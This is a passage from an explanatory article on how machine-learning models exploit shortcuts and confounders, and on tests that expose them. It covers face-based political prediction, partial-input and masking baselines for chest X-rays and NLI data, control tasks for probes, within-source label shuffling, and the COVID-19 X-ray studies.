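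Head tilt may still have differed slightly between liberals and conservatives. The photographers checked that both ears looked the same size, which reveals whether a head is turned to the side but not whether it is tipped up or down. To prevent tipping, they relied on their instructions and on a look at the chin. Lower-face size was the only facial measurement that predicted politics after adjustment for age and sex, and it was slightly smaller in liberals. In the average pictures, liberals also had smaller chins, and their noses and lips sat lower. Tipping the head slightly forward would produce all of these differences.

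Kosinski and colleagues saw no difference in head orientation between the average faces, but a difference of a degree or two would be hard to see. There is no evidence that liberals sat differently than conservatives in the laboratory, though on Facebook they tended to face the camera more directly. If the tilt explanation is right, the same small habit would also have to appear in politicians' portraits, which is possible but makes the explanation less plausible.

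Ancestry is another possible explanation. The study recorded ethnicity only as white or not white, which it calls simplistic. Results were similar for white participants alone, but white Americans whose families came from different parts of Europe may differ a little in both facial shape and politics. A model could use those differences to predict politics even if there were no direct link between a person's face and views.

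Researchers could answer the question about tilt with three-dimensional scans, by turning every face to exactly the same angle and checking whether its shape still predicted politics in people the model had not seen. About 160 new participants would give an 80% chance of detecting a correlation of 0.22, and about 780 would give the same chance of detecting a correlation of 0.1. Comparing siblings would help rule out ancestry as the explanation, since they share it. If a model still predicted which of two brothers was more conservative from scans taken at the same angle, that would be strong evidence that facial structure carries some information about politics. The same two tests would work for sexual orientation.

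### Whether accuracy can reveal a cause

Physiognomy is the practice of reading character from the body. The Babylonians looked for omens in faces, and Aristotle took the practice seriously. In the eighteenth century the Swiss writer Johann Kaspar Lavater taught that good people were handsome and bad people ugly. A century later the Italian Cesare Lombroso claimed to recognise "born criminals" by their features. Andrews and colleagues trace how such ideas helped justify slavery, forced sterilisation and genocide. They also show that physiognomy always had critics. The Greek physician Galen complained that physiognomists noted which features went with which character traits but never explained why.

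This history is a good reason to demand strong evidence and to worry about how people will use a model, but it doesn't show whether a correlation of 0.22 is real. Andrews and colleagues make a better argument about inference, objecting that researchers treat a model's accuracy as confirmation of a theory about causes. Their examples include Kosinski and Wang, who did this with a theory about hormones, and Kachur and co-workers, who predicted personality from uploaded photographs and took the result as a sign of "a potential biological basis" for the link.

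Andrews and colleagues are right that accuracy alone can't support such a conclusion. A result favours one explanation over another only if it is more likely under that explanation. An AUC of 0.81 would be equally unsurprising whether gay and straight men had different jaws or held their cameras differently. The laboratory study of politics is better evidence for an anatomical explanation because it removed many other explanations, even though its model was much less accurate.

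Some of their other arguments are weaker. They draw on Georg Christoph Lichtenberg, an eighteenth-century critic of Lavater, who wrote that a human life is far more complicated than the weather, which nobody could forecast two days ahead. But complexity can make predictions poor without making them impossible. Falling air pressure was a useful sign of rain long before anyone could forecast the weather well. They also share Galen's demand for a causal mechanism, but thermometers were useful before anyone had a theory of heat, and supporters of face reading have proposed plenty of mechanisms. Kosinski and colleagues suggest that people may treat someone with a large jaw as dominant until he becomes dominant, that genes may affect both faces and politics, and that liberals may smile more and get different wrinkles. These mechanisms could explain almost any difference between liberal and conservative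 faces, so finding a difference does little to support them.

Defenders can answer that a correlation which keeps appearing in new samples must reflect something real. Even a critic such as Sublime (2024), in *The Return of Pseudosciences in Artificial Intelligence*, accepts that the correlations exist and that models can generalise, but disputes the causal meaning people give them. Sublime goes too far in suggesting that a model which infers a disease from its symptoms has cause and effect backwards. Doctors also reason from symptoms to diseases, and this is fine unless someone concludes that the symptoms cause the disease.

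The defenders are right that a repeated correlation needs an explanation, but habits of self-presentation could be that explanation. In the 2021 study, models trained on one group of users and tested on another still ranked 68% of pairs correctly on average, so a quirk of a single website probably doesn't explain the whole result. The result could still reflect habits that Americans, Canadians and Britons share, such as how people of different politics like to look in a profile picture.

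Kosinski and Wang also say that modern science supports the physiognomists' main claim, that faces show character to some extent, because people judging faces do slightly better than chance. Whether that is true depends on what counts as the face. Lichtenberg defined physiognomy as reading the mind from the form of the body, "exclusive of all temporary signs of emotions". By that definition, a model that predicts from smiles, glasses or camera angle does not support physiognomy, however accurate it is.

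## Testing with the evidence removed or the target made meaningless

Nobody can list every cue a model might find in a face. A researcher who doesn't know which shortcut to look for can delete the part of the input that should contain the evidence and check whether a model still scores well. The researcher can also keep the input and replace the labels with meaningless ones. If the score barely changes in either test, the original score was not good evidence that the model measures the construct.

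### How to delete the evidence

*Misleading Failures of Partial-input Baselines* (Feng, Wallace and Boyd-Graber, 2019) describes the usual procedure. Researchers choose which part of the input to keep, cut every training and test example down to that part, train a new model from scratch, and test it on the cut-down test examples. A score clearly above chance shows that the remaining part predicts the label.

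A quicker version skips the retraining and gives the cut-down examples to the original model. This shows how one particular model's answers change when something is missing, rather than what a model could learn from the rest of the input. The change is hard to interpret if the model was never trained on pictures with parts blacked out. *Missingness Bias in Model Debugging* (2022) blacked out random patches of photographs and found that one common type of image network changed its answers after far fewer patches were blacked out than another type did. A drop in accuracy may therefore be partly due to the black patches themselves and not to the loss of what they cover.

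### Chest X-rays without the lungs

Sourget, Hestbek-Møller and colleagues (2025), in *Mask of Truth*, tried both versions on 93,203 chest X-rays from a collection called PadChest. The labels covered five conditions, including pneumonia, an enlarged heart and effusion, which is fluid around the lungs. The researchers trained separate networks on five versions of the images:

- the whole X-ray
- the X-ray with the lungs blacked out along their outline
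- the X-ray with a rectangle around the lungs blacked out
- only the lungs
- only the rectangle around the lungs

For effusion, the networks had AUCs between 0.85 and 0.93 when the test images were masked the same way as the training images. Even with the whole rectangle blacked out, which removes much of the picture, the lowest AUC for any condition was 0.74, for pneumonia.

Chance is too low a baseline here, because a patient's age and sex help to predict illness and may be visible outside the lungs. Sourget and colleagues therefore trained a simple model on birth year, sex and the direction of the X-ray beam. Its AUCs ranged from 0.60 for pneumonia to 0.77 for an enlarged heart. The networks given images with the lungs hidden scored higher, so the rest of the image must contain other clues to the label, perhaps including pacemakers or traces of the equipment.

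Some of those clues could be medically legitimate. Blacking out only the lungs leaves the heart visible, and fluid can collect just outside the masked area. To check, Sourget and colleagues showed masked images to a radiology resident, who found only 2 of the 35 conditions present in images without lungs, one of them an enlarged heart. But the resident also found whole images difficult to read without knowing the direction of the beam, so this small test can't rule out legitimate signs that a network could use.

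When retested, the networks trained on whole X-rays did better with the lungs hidden than with only the lungs visible. For three conditions, their scores with only the lungs visible were near or below chance. The unfamiliar black surroundings may explain some of this poor performance, but they can't explain the high scores of the networks trained on X-rays with the lungs hidden.

### A glaucoma test that gave no warning

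Sourget and colleagues also used Chákṣu, a set of 1,345 photographs of the back of the eye. Doctors look for glaucoma in the optic disc, where the optic nerve leaves the eye, and compare the disc with the hollow at its centre, called the cup. These are the AUCs when training and test images had the same masking:

| Visible part of the photograph | AUC |
|---|---|
| Everything | 0.68 |
| Only the disc | 0.78 |
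| Only a rectangle around the disc | 0.64 |
| Everything except the disc | 0.58 |
| Everything except the rectangle | 0.44 |

The networks do best with the disc alone and about as well as chance without it, which is roughly what we would expect if they used the right evidence. But hiding the whole disc can't show whether a network compares the cup with the disc or uses only the disc's size, which is not by itself a sign of glaucoma.

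The researchers therefore enlarged the masks slightly for only one group of eyes, either the healthy ones or those with glaucoma. The AUC of the network trained only on discs rose to 1.0 at the smallest enlargement they tried, so the network had evidently been using the size of the visible area. This is weaker evidence about the network trained on whole photographs, because those have no mask outline. Enlarging a mask changes that outline and exposes some surrounding tissue, but it doesn't change the disc.

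Masking can reveal that a model relies on the wrong part of an image, but not that it uses the wrong feature of the right part.

### What the outline of a mask gives away

The outline may also help explain why the networks did better with only the disc than with the whole photograph. A cut-out disc would clearly show its size even if every pixel inside it were blank.

Rong, Leemann and colleagues (2022) analyse this kind of leak in *A Consistent and Efficient Evaluation Strategy for Attribution Methods*. Suppose a model has to say whether an object is on the left or the right of a picture. Blacking out the object doesn't hide the answer, because the black patch is in the same place. Let C be the correct class, M the shape of the mask and x′ the masked image, and let I stand for mutual information, which measures how much one thing reveals about another. Then

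I(x′; C) = I(C; x′ | M) + I(C; M) − I(C; M | x′).

The left side is everything a retrained model could learn about the class from the masked image. The researcher wants to measure only I(C; x′ | M), the information in the surviving pixels. I(C; M) is the information in the mask's shape, and I(C; M | x′) is what the shape would add once the masked image is known. If every deleted pixel has a special value that appears nowhere else, the mask's shape can be recovered from the image, so I(C; M | x′) is zero and all the class information in the shape counts towards the score.

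The leak is large enough to matter in ordinary photographs. *Towards Improved Input Masking for Convolutional Neural Networks* (2022) found that for objects with a distinctive shape, such as sunglasses and obelisks, blacking out the object reduced a model's accuracy much less than masking it with a method that conceals the outline. Disease can also change the outline of the lungs, so Sourget and colleagues added the rectangles to hide it. A rectangle still shows roughly how big the lungs are. Rong and colleagues instead fill the hole with noisy estimates based on the surrounding pixels, so that its shape is hard to recover. Researchers still use their correction, for example in *Spectral Integrated Gradients for Coarse-to-Fine Feature Attribution* (2026).

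### Judging a pair of sentences from one of them

As mentioned earlier, the word "never" makes a "contradiction" label more likely in a standard set of sentence pairs. *Annotation Artifacts in Natural Language Inference Data* (Gururangan, Swayamdipta and colleagues, 2018) explains how such patterns arise. The creators of a dataset called SNLI showed paid workers a photo caption and asked them to write three sentences: one definitely true given the caption, one that might be true, and one definitely false. A model is given the caption and one of these sentences, and has to work out which of the three kinds it is.

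Gururangan and colleagues deleted the captions and trained a simple classifier on the new sentences alone. It was right 67.0% of the time, compared with 34.3% for always giving the most common answer. On MultiNLI, a later dataset with more varied texts, it scored 53.9% and 52.3% on two test sets, where always giving the most common answer scored about 35%.

The workers had fallen into habits. To write something false, they often used "nobody" or "no", said that someone was sleeping, or wrote about cats, because many of the captions were about dogs. To write something true, they replaced "dog" with "animal", as the example in their instructions did. Each label could be correct, so someone checking the pairs one by one would have seen nothing wrong.

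*Hypothesis Only Baselines in Natural Language Inference* (2018) ran the same kind of test on ten datasets and recommended reporting the result for future datasets. *Hypothesis-only Biases in Large Language Model-Elicited Natural Language Inference* (2024) found that one sentence was often enough to predict the label even when language models, rather than workers, wrote the sentences. Classifiers trained on one language model's sentences also did better on other language models' sentences than on people's, so language models may share some writing patterns.

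### An available shortcut may go unused

Gururangan and colleagues concluded that models given both sentences rely heavily on these patterns. They divided the test pairs into easy ones, which the classifier had labeled correctly without the caption, and hard ones, which it had labeled incorrectly. The best of three models given both sentences scored 93.4% on the easy pairs and 72.7% on the hard ones. That gap suggests that the patterns helped. But a model that relied only on the classifier's cues would have failed nearly all the hard pairs, so the 72.7% score shows that the best model was also using the captions.

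In *Partial-input baselines show that NLI models can ignore context, but they don't*, Srikanth and Rudinger (2022) tested directly whether models ignore the caption. They rewrote the captions of 300 SNLI pairs so that the correct answer changed, and left the second sentence of each pair unchanged. In one pair, the caption described a girl walking an ox through a green field, and the second sentence described her riding it in a desert. The new caption put her on the ox in the Sahara. A model that ignored captions would have kept its old answer, which was now wrong.

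The language model RoBERTa, trained on the ordinary pairs, got about 73% of the rewritten ones right. Its worst result was 42%, on pairs where "might be true" had become "definitely true". The paper's title is therefore a little too confident, but RoBERTa clearly used the captions much of the time. A high score from a partial input shows that a shortcut is available, but only a test of the full model can show whether it uses that shortcut.

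*Vision-language models for chest radiography do not always need the image* (Lotfinia, Ziegelmayer and colleagues, 2026) reports more mixed results from a similar audit, in which eight systems answered 2,548 yes-or-no questions about chest X-rays. A medical language model that received no images answered 55.3% correctly, beating two of the five systems that received both the question and the X-ray. On a subset where the answer was always yes, the language model scored 91.8%, but a program that always said yes would have scored 100%.

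Removing the X-rays was less informative for the other systems. When Lotfinia and colleagues replaced every X-ray with the same photograph of a cat, three systems either declined to answer questions about a finding or answered no. They kept 25% to 41% of their correct answers because the correct answer had been no. Replacing each X-ray with one from a patient with the opposite label was a better test. Those three systems changed about half of their correct answers, whereas another system, LLaVA-Med, answered yes regardless of the image.

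### A failed test doesn't prove the data clean

Feng and colleagues built a dataset that passes the partial-input test but is trivial to solve. They added one code word to each sentence of a pair, and the combination determines the label. With A in the first sentence, for example, B in the second means "definitely true", D means "might be true" and F means "definitely false". The code words are balanced so that neither sentence alone gives any clue to the label. A model that sees both sentences can get every answer right by matching the code words, without understanding the sentences.

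Real data contain weaker versions of this. On SNLI, a classifier that saw only the second sentence scored 70.1%. When Feng and colleagues also gave it the last noun of the caption, it scored 74.6%, solving about 15% of the pairs it had previously got wrong. In one of these pairs, the second sentence was "The young boy is crying" and the caption's last noun was "camera". Captions that mention a camera often describe a child smiling at it, so the classifier correctly guessed that the sentence was false. This shortcut doesn't require reasoning about the caption, and a test on either sentence alone would not have revealed it.

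### Giving every word a random label

A researcher can leave a model's input intact and still check how much it could score without the construct, by training it on a control target, a deliberately meaningless label. Hewitt and Liang (2019), in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, developed this method for probes, small classifiers trained on the internal activity of a larger model. A probe that predicts from this activity whether a word is a noun or a verb may just have memorised each word's usual part of speech, though researchers often conclude from its success that the larger model represents grammar.

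Hewitt and Liang assigned every word in the vocabulary one of 45 random tags, the same number as in the real task, and kept a word's tag the same wherever it appeared. "Dog" might always be 17 and "ran" always 4. These tags have nothing to do with grammar, so a probe can learn them only by remembering which tag goes with which word. They then calculated

selectivity = accuracy on the real task − accuracy on the control task.

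The results for a language model called ELMo were:

| Probe | Parts of speech | Random tags | Selectivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 97.2% | 71.2% | 26.0 |
| Neural network with a hidden layer of 1,000 units | 97.3% | 92.8% | 4.5 |
| Neural network with a hidden layer of 10 units | 97.2% | 80.6% | 16.6 |

All three look equally good on the real task. But the large network can memorise almost anything, so its 97.3% is weak evidence that ELMo represents grammar. Low selectivity shows only that the network could have memorised the parts of speech.

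A high control score may also come partly from the model being probed. *Probing via Prompting* (2022) describes a probe that scored 74.48% on random tags and questions the assumption that the probe alone was responsible. A random tag depends only on the word, so if the model's activity makes words easy to tell apart, it also makes their tags easy to learn.

The tags in a control task have to be random but still learnable, so each word must keep the same tag wherever it appears. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a survey of research on the workings of language models, omits this requirement when it describes a control task as assigning random labels to inputs. If "dog" had a new random tag each time it appeared, no probe could beat chance on new sentences, however good it was at memorising, and the control would make every probe look selective.

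### Shuffling labels within each source

The same mistake is easy to make when testing for a source. In the earlier example with two websites, website A supplied 450 of the 500 positive photographs and 50 of the 500 negative ones, so a model that recognises only the website is 90% accurate. Suppose a researcher shuffles the labels, retrains the model and compares the scores. The result depends on how the researcher shuffles:

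| Labels | Positives from website A | Accuracy from the website alone | AUC from the website alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 450 | 90% | 0.9 |
| Shuffled across all photographs | about 250 | about 50% | about 0.5 |
| Shuffled within each website | 450 | 90% | 0.9 |

Shuffling all the labels together breaks their link to the website as well as to the construct. Accuracy falls from 90% to about 50%, and the researcher may wrongly conclude that the model had been detecting the construct. Shuffling the labels within each website leaves 450 positive labels on website A, so the website still predicts the label as well as before. The right baseline is therefore 90%, and the model has not beaten it. If it had scored 95%, something other than the website would have to explain the difference, though that could still be lighting or age.

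*Using permutations to detect, quantify and correct for confounding* (Chaibub Neto, 2018) repeats the shuffle many times, retraining and testing the model each time, to see how much the baseline varies by chance. In one simulation, the baseline AUC was close to 0.9 and the real model scored about 0.98, so it had learned something beyond the known cue. In another, the real model scored about 0.75, well within the range of the shuffled scores.

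Shuffling labels within each source would not have helped Wu and Zhang's study of criminality. All the photographs from a given source had the same label, so the shuffle would have left every label unchanged and the baseline would have equalled the original score. No analysis of those photographs can separate the source from the label.

A strong link between source and label causes trouble even when it is incomplete. *Measuring the effects of confounders in medical supervised classification problems* (2019) points out that many shuffled labels will still be correct. In the website example, 82% of labels stay the same (0.9² + 0.1²), and a perfect detector of the construct that couldn't tell the websites apart would score 82% on the shuffled labels. So a baseline well above 50% doesn't prove that the model has learned to use the source, although Chaibub Neto's test for confounding assumes it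 does. Beating the baseline is still evidence that the model uses something besides the source.

The method also works only for sources that someone has recorded in enough detail. Shuffling within broad age groups, for example, would underestimate how much a model gains from age.

*Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) applies the same idea to language models that write out their reasoning. Mehrafarin and Konstas copied the model's internal state at each reasoning step into a run where it had to answer immediately, and recorded whether the answer was correct. For one model, a probe could predict this from the copied state with an average AUC of 0.836 over 25 tasks. But states from early in the reasoning work more often, so the probe might only have been detecting position. When they shuffled the labels among states at the same position, the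 average fell to 0.552. Position therefore explains little of the result, although the probe could still be using other cues, such as which word a state belongs to.

### Networks that have learned nothing

A researcher can also keep the measuring procedure and replace the thing it measures, as Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025) did in *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*. They studied sparse autoencoders, which re-express a language model's internal activity as a small number of active features chosen from a very large set. Researchers hope that each feature corresponds to a concept the model has learned. To check, they have another language model describe when a feature is active, then test whether the description is enough to identify the words that activate it.

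Heap and colleagues ran this procedure on trained language models with up to 6.9 billion parameters, and on copies whose parameters they had replaced with random numbers. In many cases the scores were similar. For the largest model, they overlapped across the layers, while a control that fed the model random noise in place of words scored near chance. The trained versions had a larger advantage in smaller models.

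The features of the random networks were mostly simple and easy to describe. One responded to the word "trainers" and another to "small". Each word still enters a random network as its own pattern of numbers, and the layers probably preserve enough of that pattern for an autoencoder to find. In the later layers of the trained models, features tended to respond to a wider range of words. Heap and colleagues found this difference by measuring how widely each feature's activity was spread across words, but the usual score did not reflect it.

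Their result resembles Maul's with the blank questionnaire. A good score on this test can't show that a model has learned a concept if a model that has learned nothing gets a similar score. They don't claim that sparse autoencoders find nothing in trained models.

Tools for finding shortcuts need the same kind of check. When Cajas and colleagues ran 12 detection methods on artificial data with no shortcut in it, three of them produced a false alarm every time. Requiring at least seven methods to agree eliminated the false alarms. On real chest X-rays from the CheXpert dataset, six to eight of 13 methods indicated that a network's internal activity revealed the patient's sex. Without the three unreliable methods, the count was only three to five out of ten.

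## Testing on new sources and with edited images

Researchers who know where each example came from can check whether a network can recognise the source, how well the source predicts the label, and how the model scores when the source no longer helps. If the source and the label can't be separated in the available data, they can edit individual images and see how the model's output changes.

### Naming the dataset

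The simplest test is to train a network to predict the source from the input. *A Decade's Battle on Dataset Bias* (Liu and He, 2024) tried this on three large image collections: YFCC, from the photo site Flickr, and CC and DataComp, from the wider web. After training on a million images from each, a network named the right collection for 84.7% of new images, where guessing would give 33.3%. Twenty machine learning researchers, who could browse labelled examples without a time limit, averaged 45.4%. A network with only 7,000 adjustable numbers reached 72.4%.

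As a control, Liu and He drew three pretend datasets at random from YFCC alone. A network could memorise which training image belonged to which set, but it scored only about 33% on new images. The 84.7% must therefore come from real differences between the collections.

It is less clear what those differences are. The human participants mentioned people and scenery in YFCC, and products and white backgrounds in DataComp. Accuracy stayed well above chance when Liu and He blurred the images, added noise or shrank them, so they concluded that the network was using more than faint technical traces. Saleknia and Sabokrou (2026) reply in *What Are We Really Measuring?* that these changes left one trace largely intact. The collections store images at different sizes, and resizing them all to the same size leaves marks that depend on the original size. Saleknia and Sabokrou gave three trained networks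 1,000 meaningless textures measuring 100 by 100 pixels, a common size in DataComp, and each network assigned between 746 and 831 of them to DataComp.

Saleknia and Sabokrou also grouped the images by content without using the collections' names. The groups matched the collections only 47% of the time, so they concluded that the content hardly differs. That conclusion is too strong, because grouping picks out the largest differences among images, such as people versus products, and can miss a smaller difference between collections. A simple classifier trained on the same content features identified the right collection 67% of the time, though those features may still contain some trace of image size. Differences in content and marks left by resizing can both serve as shortcuts, and a person looking through the images would probably miss the resizing marks.

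### When a detectable source matters

A model gains from recognising the source only if the source also predicts the label. In *Confounding variables can degrade generalization performance of radiological deep learning models*, the preprint of the pneumonia study described earlier, Zech, Badgeley and colleagues (2018) give an example in which the source barely predicts the label. A network correctly identified whether each of 6,254 test X-rays came from Mount Sinai's inpatient wards or its emergency department. The departments used machines from different manufacturers, and the emergency images were stored with light and dark reversed, which the researchers noticed only afterwards.

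Pneumonia was more common on the wards (41.1%) than in the emergency department (32.8%), but only about 7% of these X-rays came from the emergency department. The earlier formula for two websites therefore gives an AUC of only about 0.51 for predicting pneumonia from the department alone, so recognising the department perfectly could hardly have improved the pneumonia score. Recognising the hospital system could have improved it more, since that alone gave an AUC of 0.861.

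A researcher should therefore also train a simple model to predict the label without the image, using whatever source information the records contain, such as the hospital, department, scanner and date. Its score is a baseline for the image model. Cajas and colleagues mention research in which the model of scanner strongly predicted whether a patient had a hip fracture.

### Comparing patients within one hospital

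Beating the baseline doesn't show how much of the score comes from the source. Calculating AUC separately within each source helps, because it compares only examples from the same place. The pneumonia network's AUC was 0.931 on the combined test set but only 0.805 at Mount Sinai and 0.733 at the NIH.

Going by the full counts, both patients came from the same hospital system in only about 25% of the pairs. To reach an overall AUC of 0.931, the network must have scored about 0.98 on the other 75%. A program that recognised only the hospital system would also score about 0.98 on those pairs, because the patient with pneumonia nearly always came from Mount Sinai. Only the pairs from the same hospital system give evidence that the network was using the appearance of the lungs.

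Combining test images from several hospitals can inflate a model's score even if the model was trained at only one of them. A network that Zech and colleagues trained on Mount Sinai images alone had an AUC of 0.802 there and 0.717 at the NIH, but 0.862 when they tested it on both together.

This check requires enough positives and negatives in every source. Like shuffling labels within each source, it also covers only recorded sources, so if the data doesn't record which scanner was used, differences between a hospital's scanners can still raise the AUC for that hospital.

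### Matching the groups

Researchers can also stop the source from predicting the label by matching positive and negative examples on it. They pair each positive example with a negative one from the same hospital and discard any example without a partner. The same procedure works for other recorded variables linked to both the image and the label, such as age.

Zech and colleagues balanced whole groups instead of pairing individual patients. They drew five sets of 20,000 patients, half from each hospital system, with pneumonia in 5% of each set. The sets differed in how many of the pneumonia cases came from each system. They trained a network on each set, then tested it on new patients from the same mix and on patients from Indiana, which supplied no training images. The second column below shows the result of applying the two-website formula to each set.

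| Pneumonia rate, Mount Sinai / NIH | AUC from hospital alone | Network, same mix | Network, Indiana |
|---|---|---|---|
| 9.9% / 0.1% | 0.76 | 0.899 | 0.641 |
| 9% / 1% | 0.71 | 0.860 | 0.650 |
| 5% / 5% | 0.50 | 0.739 | 0.732 |
| 1% / 9% | 0.71 | 0.807 | 0.703 |
| 0.1% / 9.9% | 0.76 | 0.849 | 0.683 |

The network trained on the balanced set had the lowest score on its own mix and the highest in Indiana. The ranking in Indiana is uncertain because only 39 of the X-rays there showed pneumonia and the 95% intervals for the best and worst networks overlap. The rise in scores on the networks' own mixes is much clearer.

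Matching can also understate a model's real skill. If doctors send the sickest patients to one ward, matching on the ward removes many of the easiest comparisons, so AUC may fall even for a model that bases its predictions only on the lungs.

### Leaving a source out

Zech and colleagues, for example, left Indiana's X-rays out of training. The network trained on all the Mount Sinai and NIH training images had an AUC of 0.931 on those two sources combined and 0.815 on Indiana. It read Indiana's X-rays no worse, since 0.815 is slightly higher than its AUC within either of the hospital systems it was trained on. The combined score was higher because it also included comparisons between patients from different hospitals. An AUC from a new source should therefore be compared with the AUCs within each old source, not with the combined score.

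A score can also fall for reasons other than a shortcut. The software that labelled Mount Sinai's X-rays counted pneumonia as present if the radiologist mentioned it as a possibility, a looser standard than the other two hospital systems used. Even a model that had learned one standard perfectly would lose points under another. Patients may also be harder to diagnose in one place than in another.

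### COVID-19 from two collections

Early in the COVID-19 pandemic, many researchers trained networks to detect the disease in chest X-rays and reported high scores. DeGrave, Janizek and Lee (2020), in *AI for radiographic COVID-19 detection selects shortcuts over signal*, noticed that many of these studies took their positive images from one collection and their negative images from another. They built a dataset the same way, taking the positives from a collection of 408 X-rays that others had gathered from journal figures and websites, and nearly all the negatives from 112,120 X-rays taken at the NIH.

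They also built a second dataset that they expected to be safer, because both halves came from the Valencia region of Spain. One hospital supplied the negatives, and several hospitals supplied the positives at a later time. They trained networks on each dataset and tested them on both:

| Training data | AUC on new images from the same dataset | AUC on the other dataset |
|---|---|---|
| Journal figures, websites and NIH | 0.992 | 0.76 |
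| Valencia region | 0.995 | 0.70 |

The networks lost about half of their advantage over chance (0.5) in the first case and 60% in the second. Taking both halves from one region did not help.

DeGrave and colleagues checked other explanations for the gap. Simpler networks showed the same gap. It also remained when the researchers counted a Spanish X-ray as positive only if a radiologist had seen signs of COVID-19 in it. They checked this because journals may prefer to print X-rays with obvious signs of disease, whereas the Spanish X-rays were labeled from laboratory tests and included patients whose lungs might look normal.

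The researchers then looked for the cues. Heat maps, which colour the parts of an image that most affect a model's output, sometimes highlighted the lungs. They frequently highlighted the markers that technicians use to label the patient's left or right side, and they also highlighted arrows and the edges of the image. The researchers also trained networks to make negative X-rays resemble positive ones, and vice versa. These networks changed the lungs much as a radiologist would expect, but they also changed the markers and borders.

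The researchers tested the markers by swapping them between a positive and a negative X-ray. The model's estimated probability of COVID-19 for the negative patient rose from about one in a million to about 50%. Only 4 of 1,000 swaps of random patches of the same size raised it more. For the positive patient, the probability fell only from over 99.99% to about 99%, so the model was also relying on other features of the image, which may or may not have been signs of COVID-19. Moving another negative patient's shoulders to the top corners of the image, where they usually appeared in positive X-rays, also raised the probability, but it stayed below 1%.

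### When the new hospital shares the shortcut

DeGrave and colleagues warn that an AUC of 0.76 on another dataset may not show how well the network detects the disease itself, because an external test can share the same shortcut. If men are more likely to be positive in both datasets, for example, a model can score better on both by recognising men. When the researchers trained networks to identify a patient's sex, or whether the X-ray beam had entered from the front or the back, the networks could also do so on the other dataset, with AUCs of at least 0.949.

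For a shortcut to work on a new dataset, it must also predict the label in the same direction there. Beam direction probably doesn't explain the 0.76. X-rays taken from the front were less common in the first dataset's COVID-19 collection than in its NIH collection (26% against 40%), but far more common among the Spanish positives than the negatives (58.1% against 4.7%). A network that learned the first pattern would do worse on the Spanish data. The patient's position is a more likely explanation, since it differed in a similar way in both datasets.

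DeGrave and colleagues conclude that only a minority of the networks' performance came from signs of COVID-19. That is plausible, but they did not measure how much of the remaining score came from shared shortcuts.

Some shortcuts are present almost everywhere. Zech and colleagues give the example of the chest drain mentioned earlier. A model that relies on the drain to identify a collapsed lung could do well at many hospitals, so adding more hospitals would not expose the shortcut, but testing the model on patients who have not yet been treated would.

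DeGrave and Janizek told Physics World that each hospital in a study should contribute both positive and negative cases, so that researchers can compare them within the same hospital. Their own two datasets largely ruled out such comparisons. *Multi-centre benchmarking of deep learning models for COVID-19 detection in chest x-rays* later retested published models on data from several hospitals, and the models fell short of the AUCs above 0.90 that many of the original papers had reported.

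### Detectors for contrast and sharpness

Cropping out markers and arrows doesn't remove every trace of the source, because machines and software also affect the contrast and sharpness of the lungs in the image. Zhang, Griner and colleagues (2023), in *Training certified detectives to track down the intrinsic shortcuts*, built detectors for these two cues. They took 46,894 normal chest X-rays, split them at random, and changed the contrast or sharpness of one half. A network trained to tell the halves apart had to learn that change, because there was no other systematic difference between them.

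They then tested the detectors on COVID-19 data from Henry Ford Health, where the positives and negatives came from the same hospitals and period. As expected, the detectors' AUCs were close to chance, between 0.47 and 0.56. When the researchers made the two groups differ in contrast or sharpness, the detectors separated them perfectly.

On COVIDx, a popular public collection, the detectors separated positive from negative images with AUCs of 0.84 for sharpness and 0.81 for contrast, although they had never been trained to recognise COVID-19. On three other collections the AUCs were close to 0.5. Zhang and colleagues also trained one COVID-19 model on COVIDx and another on the Henry Ford data, and tested both on those three collections:

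| Training data | AUC on new images from the same collection | AUC on the three other collections |
|---|---|---|
| COVIDx | 1.00 | 0.57 to 0.61 |
| Henry Ford | 0.78 | 0.75 to 0.79 |

A researcher who looked only at the first column would have chosen the wrong model. The detectors can examine a dataset before anyone trains a model on it, but they find only the cues they were built for, so a dataset that passes could still have markers that differ between its positive and negative images.

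### Adding one disease to an X-ray

A more direct way to test whether a model uses a feature is to change only that feature. Two versions of an example that differ, as nearly as possible, in a single feature are called a counterfactual pair. The marker swaps produced rough pairs by hand. *RoentMod* (Cooke, Jung and colleagues, 2026) automated the process with software that takes a real chest X-ray and a written request, such as one for a lung mass, and returns an edited X-ray of the same patient.

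Two radiologists, one still in training, examined 800 edited images without knowing which edits had been requested. They judged 93% realistic. For six conditions, the requested finding was present in 89% to 99% of the images. The software was less reliable at adding emphysema (76%) and lung nodules (70%), so the researchers dropped both.

They then took X-rays with no recorded disease, made six edited versions of each, and ran them through four existing classifiers. All four changed their scores for conditions the edits were not meant to add. If a classifier looks for each condition separately, adding fluid around the lungs should raise its score for fluid and leave its score for a hernia alone. Even Ark+, which relied the least on cues from other conditions, raised its scores for the other conditions by 20 to 58 percentile points when a lung mass was added.

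Cooke and colleagues interpret these changes as shortcut learning, in which signs of one illness raise the score for every other. This is probably right for many of the changes, but some edited images showed more than the intended condition. The radiologists found an enlarged heart in 35% to 50% of the images for most other conditions, and in 92% of those for fluid in the lungs. A classifier that raised its score for an enlarged heart may have correctly detected one. Some links are also medically reasonable, since pneumonia is common in people with lung cancer. Because the researchers measured changes in rank, a large jump could reflect a small change in probability among X-rays that all had very low scores.

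Editing may also leave traces in the image. RoentMod is built on an image generator called RoentGen, and Zhang and colleagues' contrast detector could tell RoentGen's artificial X-rays from real ones about 95% of the time. RoentMod starts from a real X-ray, and Cooke and colleagues found no major change in the overall distribution of brightness, so its traces may be weaker. Running an X-ray through RoentMod without adding a disease would show how much the classifiers react to the processing alone.

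Cooke and colleagues also trained a new classifier on a mixture of real and edited NIH X-rays. On NIH images, it had a higher AUC for all six conditions than an existing classifier trained only on real NIH X-rays. The AUC was 0.746 instead of 0.678 for pneumonia, and 0.901 instead of 0.766 for fluid in the lungs. On a Spanish collection, the new classifier had a higher AUC for five of the six conditions. Some of the gain may come from extra information in the edited images, because the generator had been trained on another hospital's X-rays.

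The new classifier relied much less on unrelated diseases, but the edits intended to remove that shortcut put a new artifact into the training data. Each edited image was meant to have exactly one added condition, so the classifier learned that one condition made the others less likely, and it tended to miss conditions in patients who had several.

### Why a heat map can mislead

Heat maps are easier to make than edited images, but they show where in an image a model gets its information, not what that information is. They usually measure how much the output would change if each pixel changed slightly. Suppose a model calculates only the average brightness of the lungs. Only the lung pixels affect the average, and they all affect it equally, so the heat map highlights exactly the lungs. A doctor might find this reassuring, even if the lungs are brighter in some images only because one hospital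 uses a different machine.

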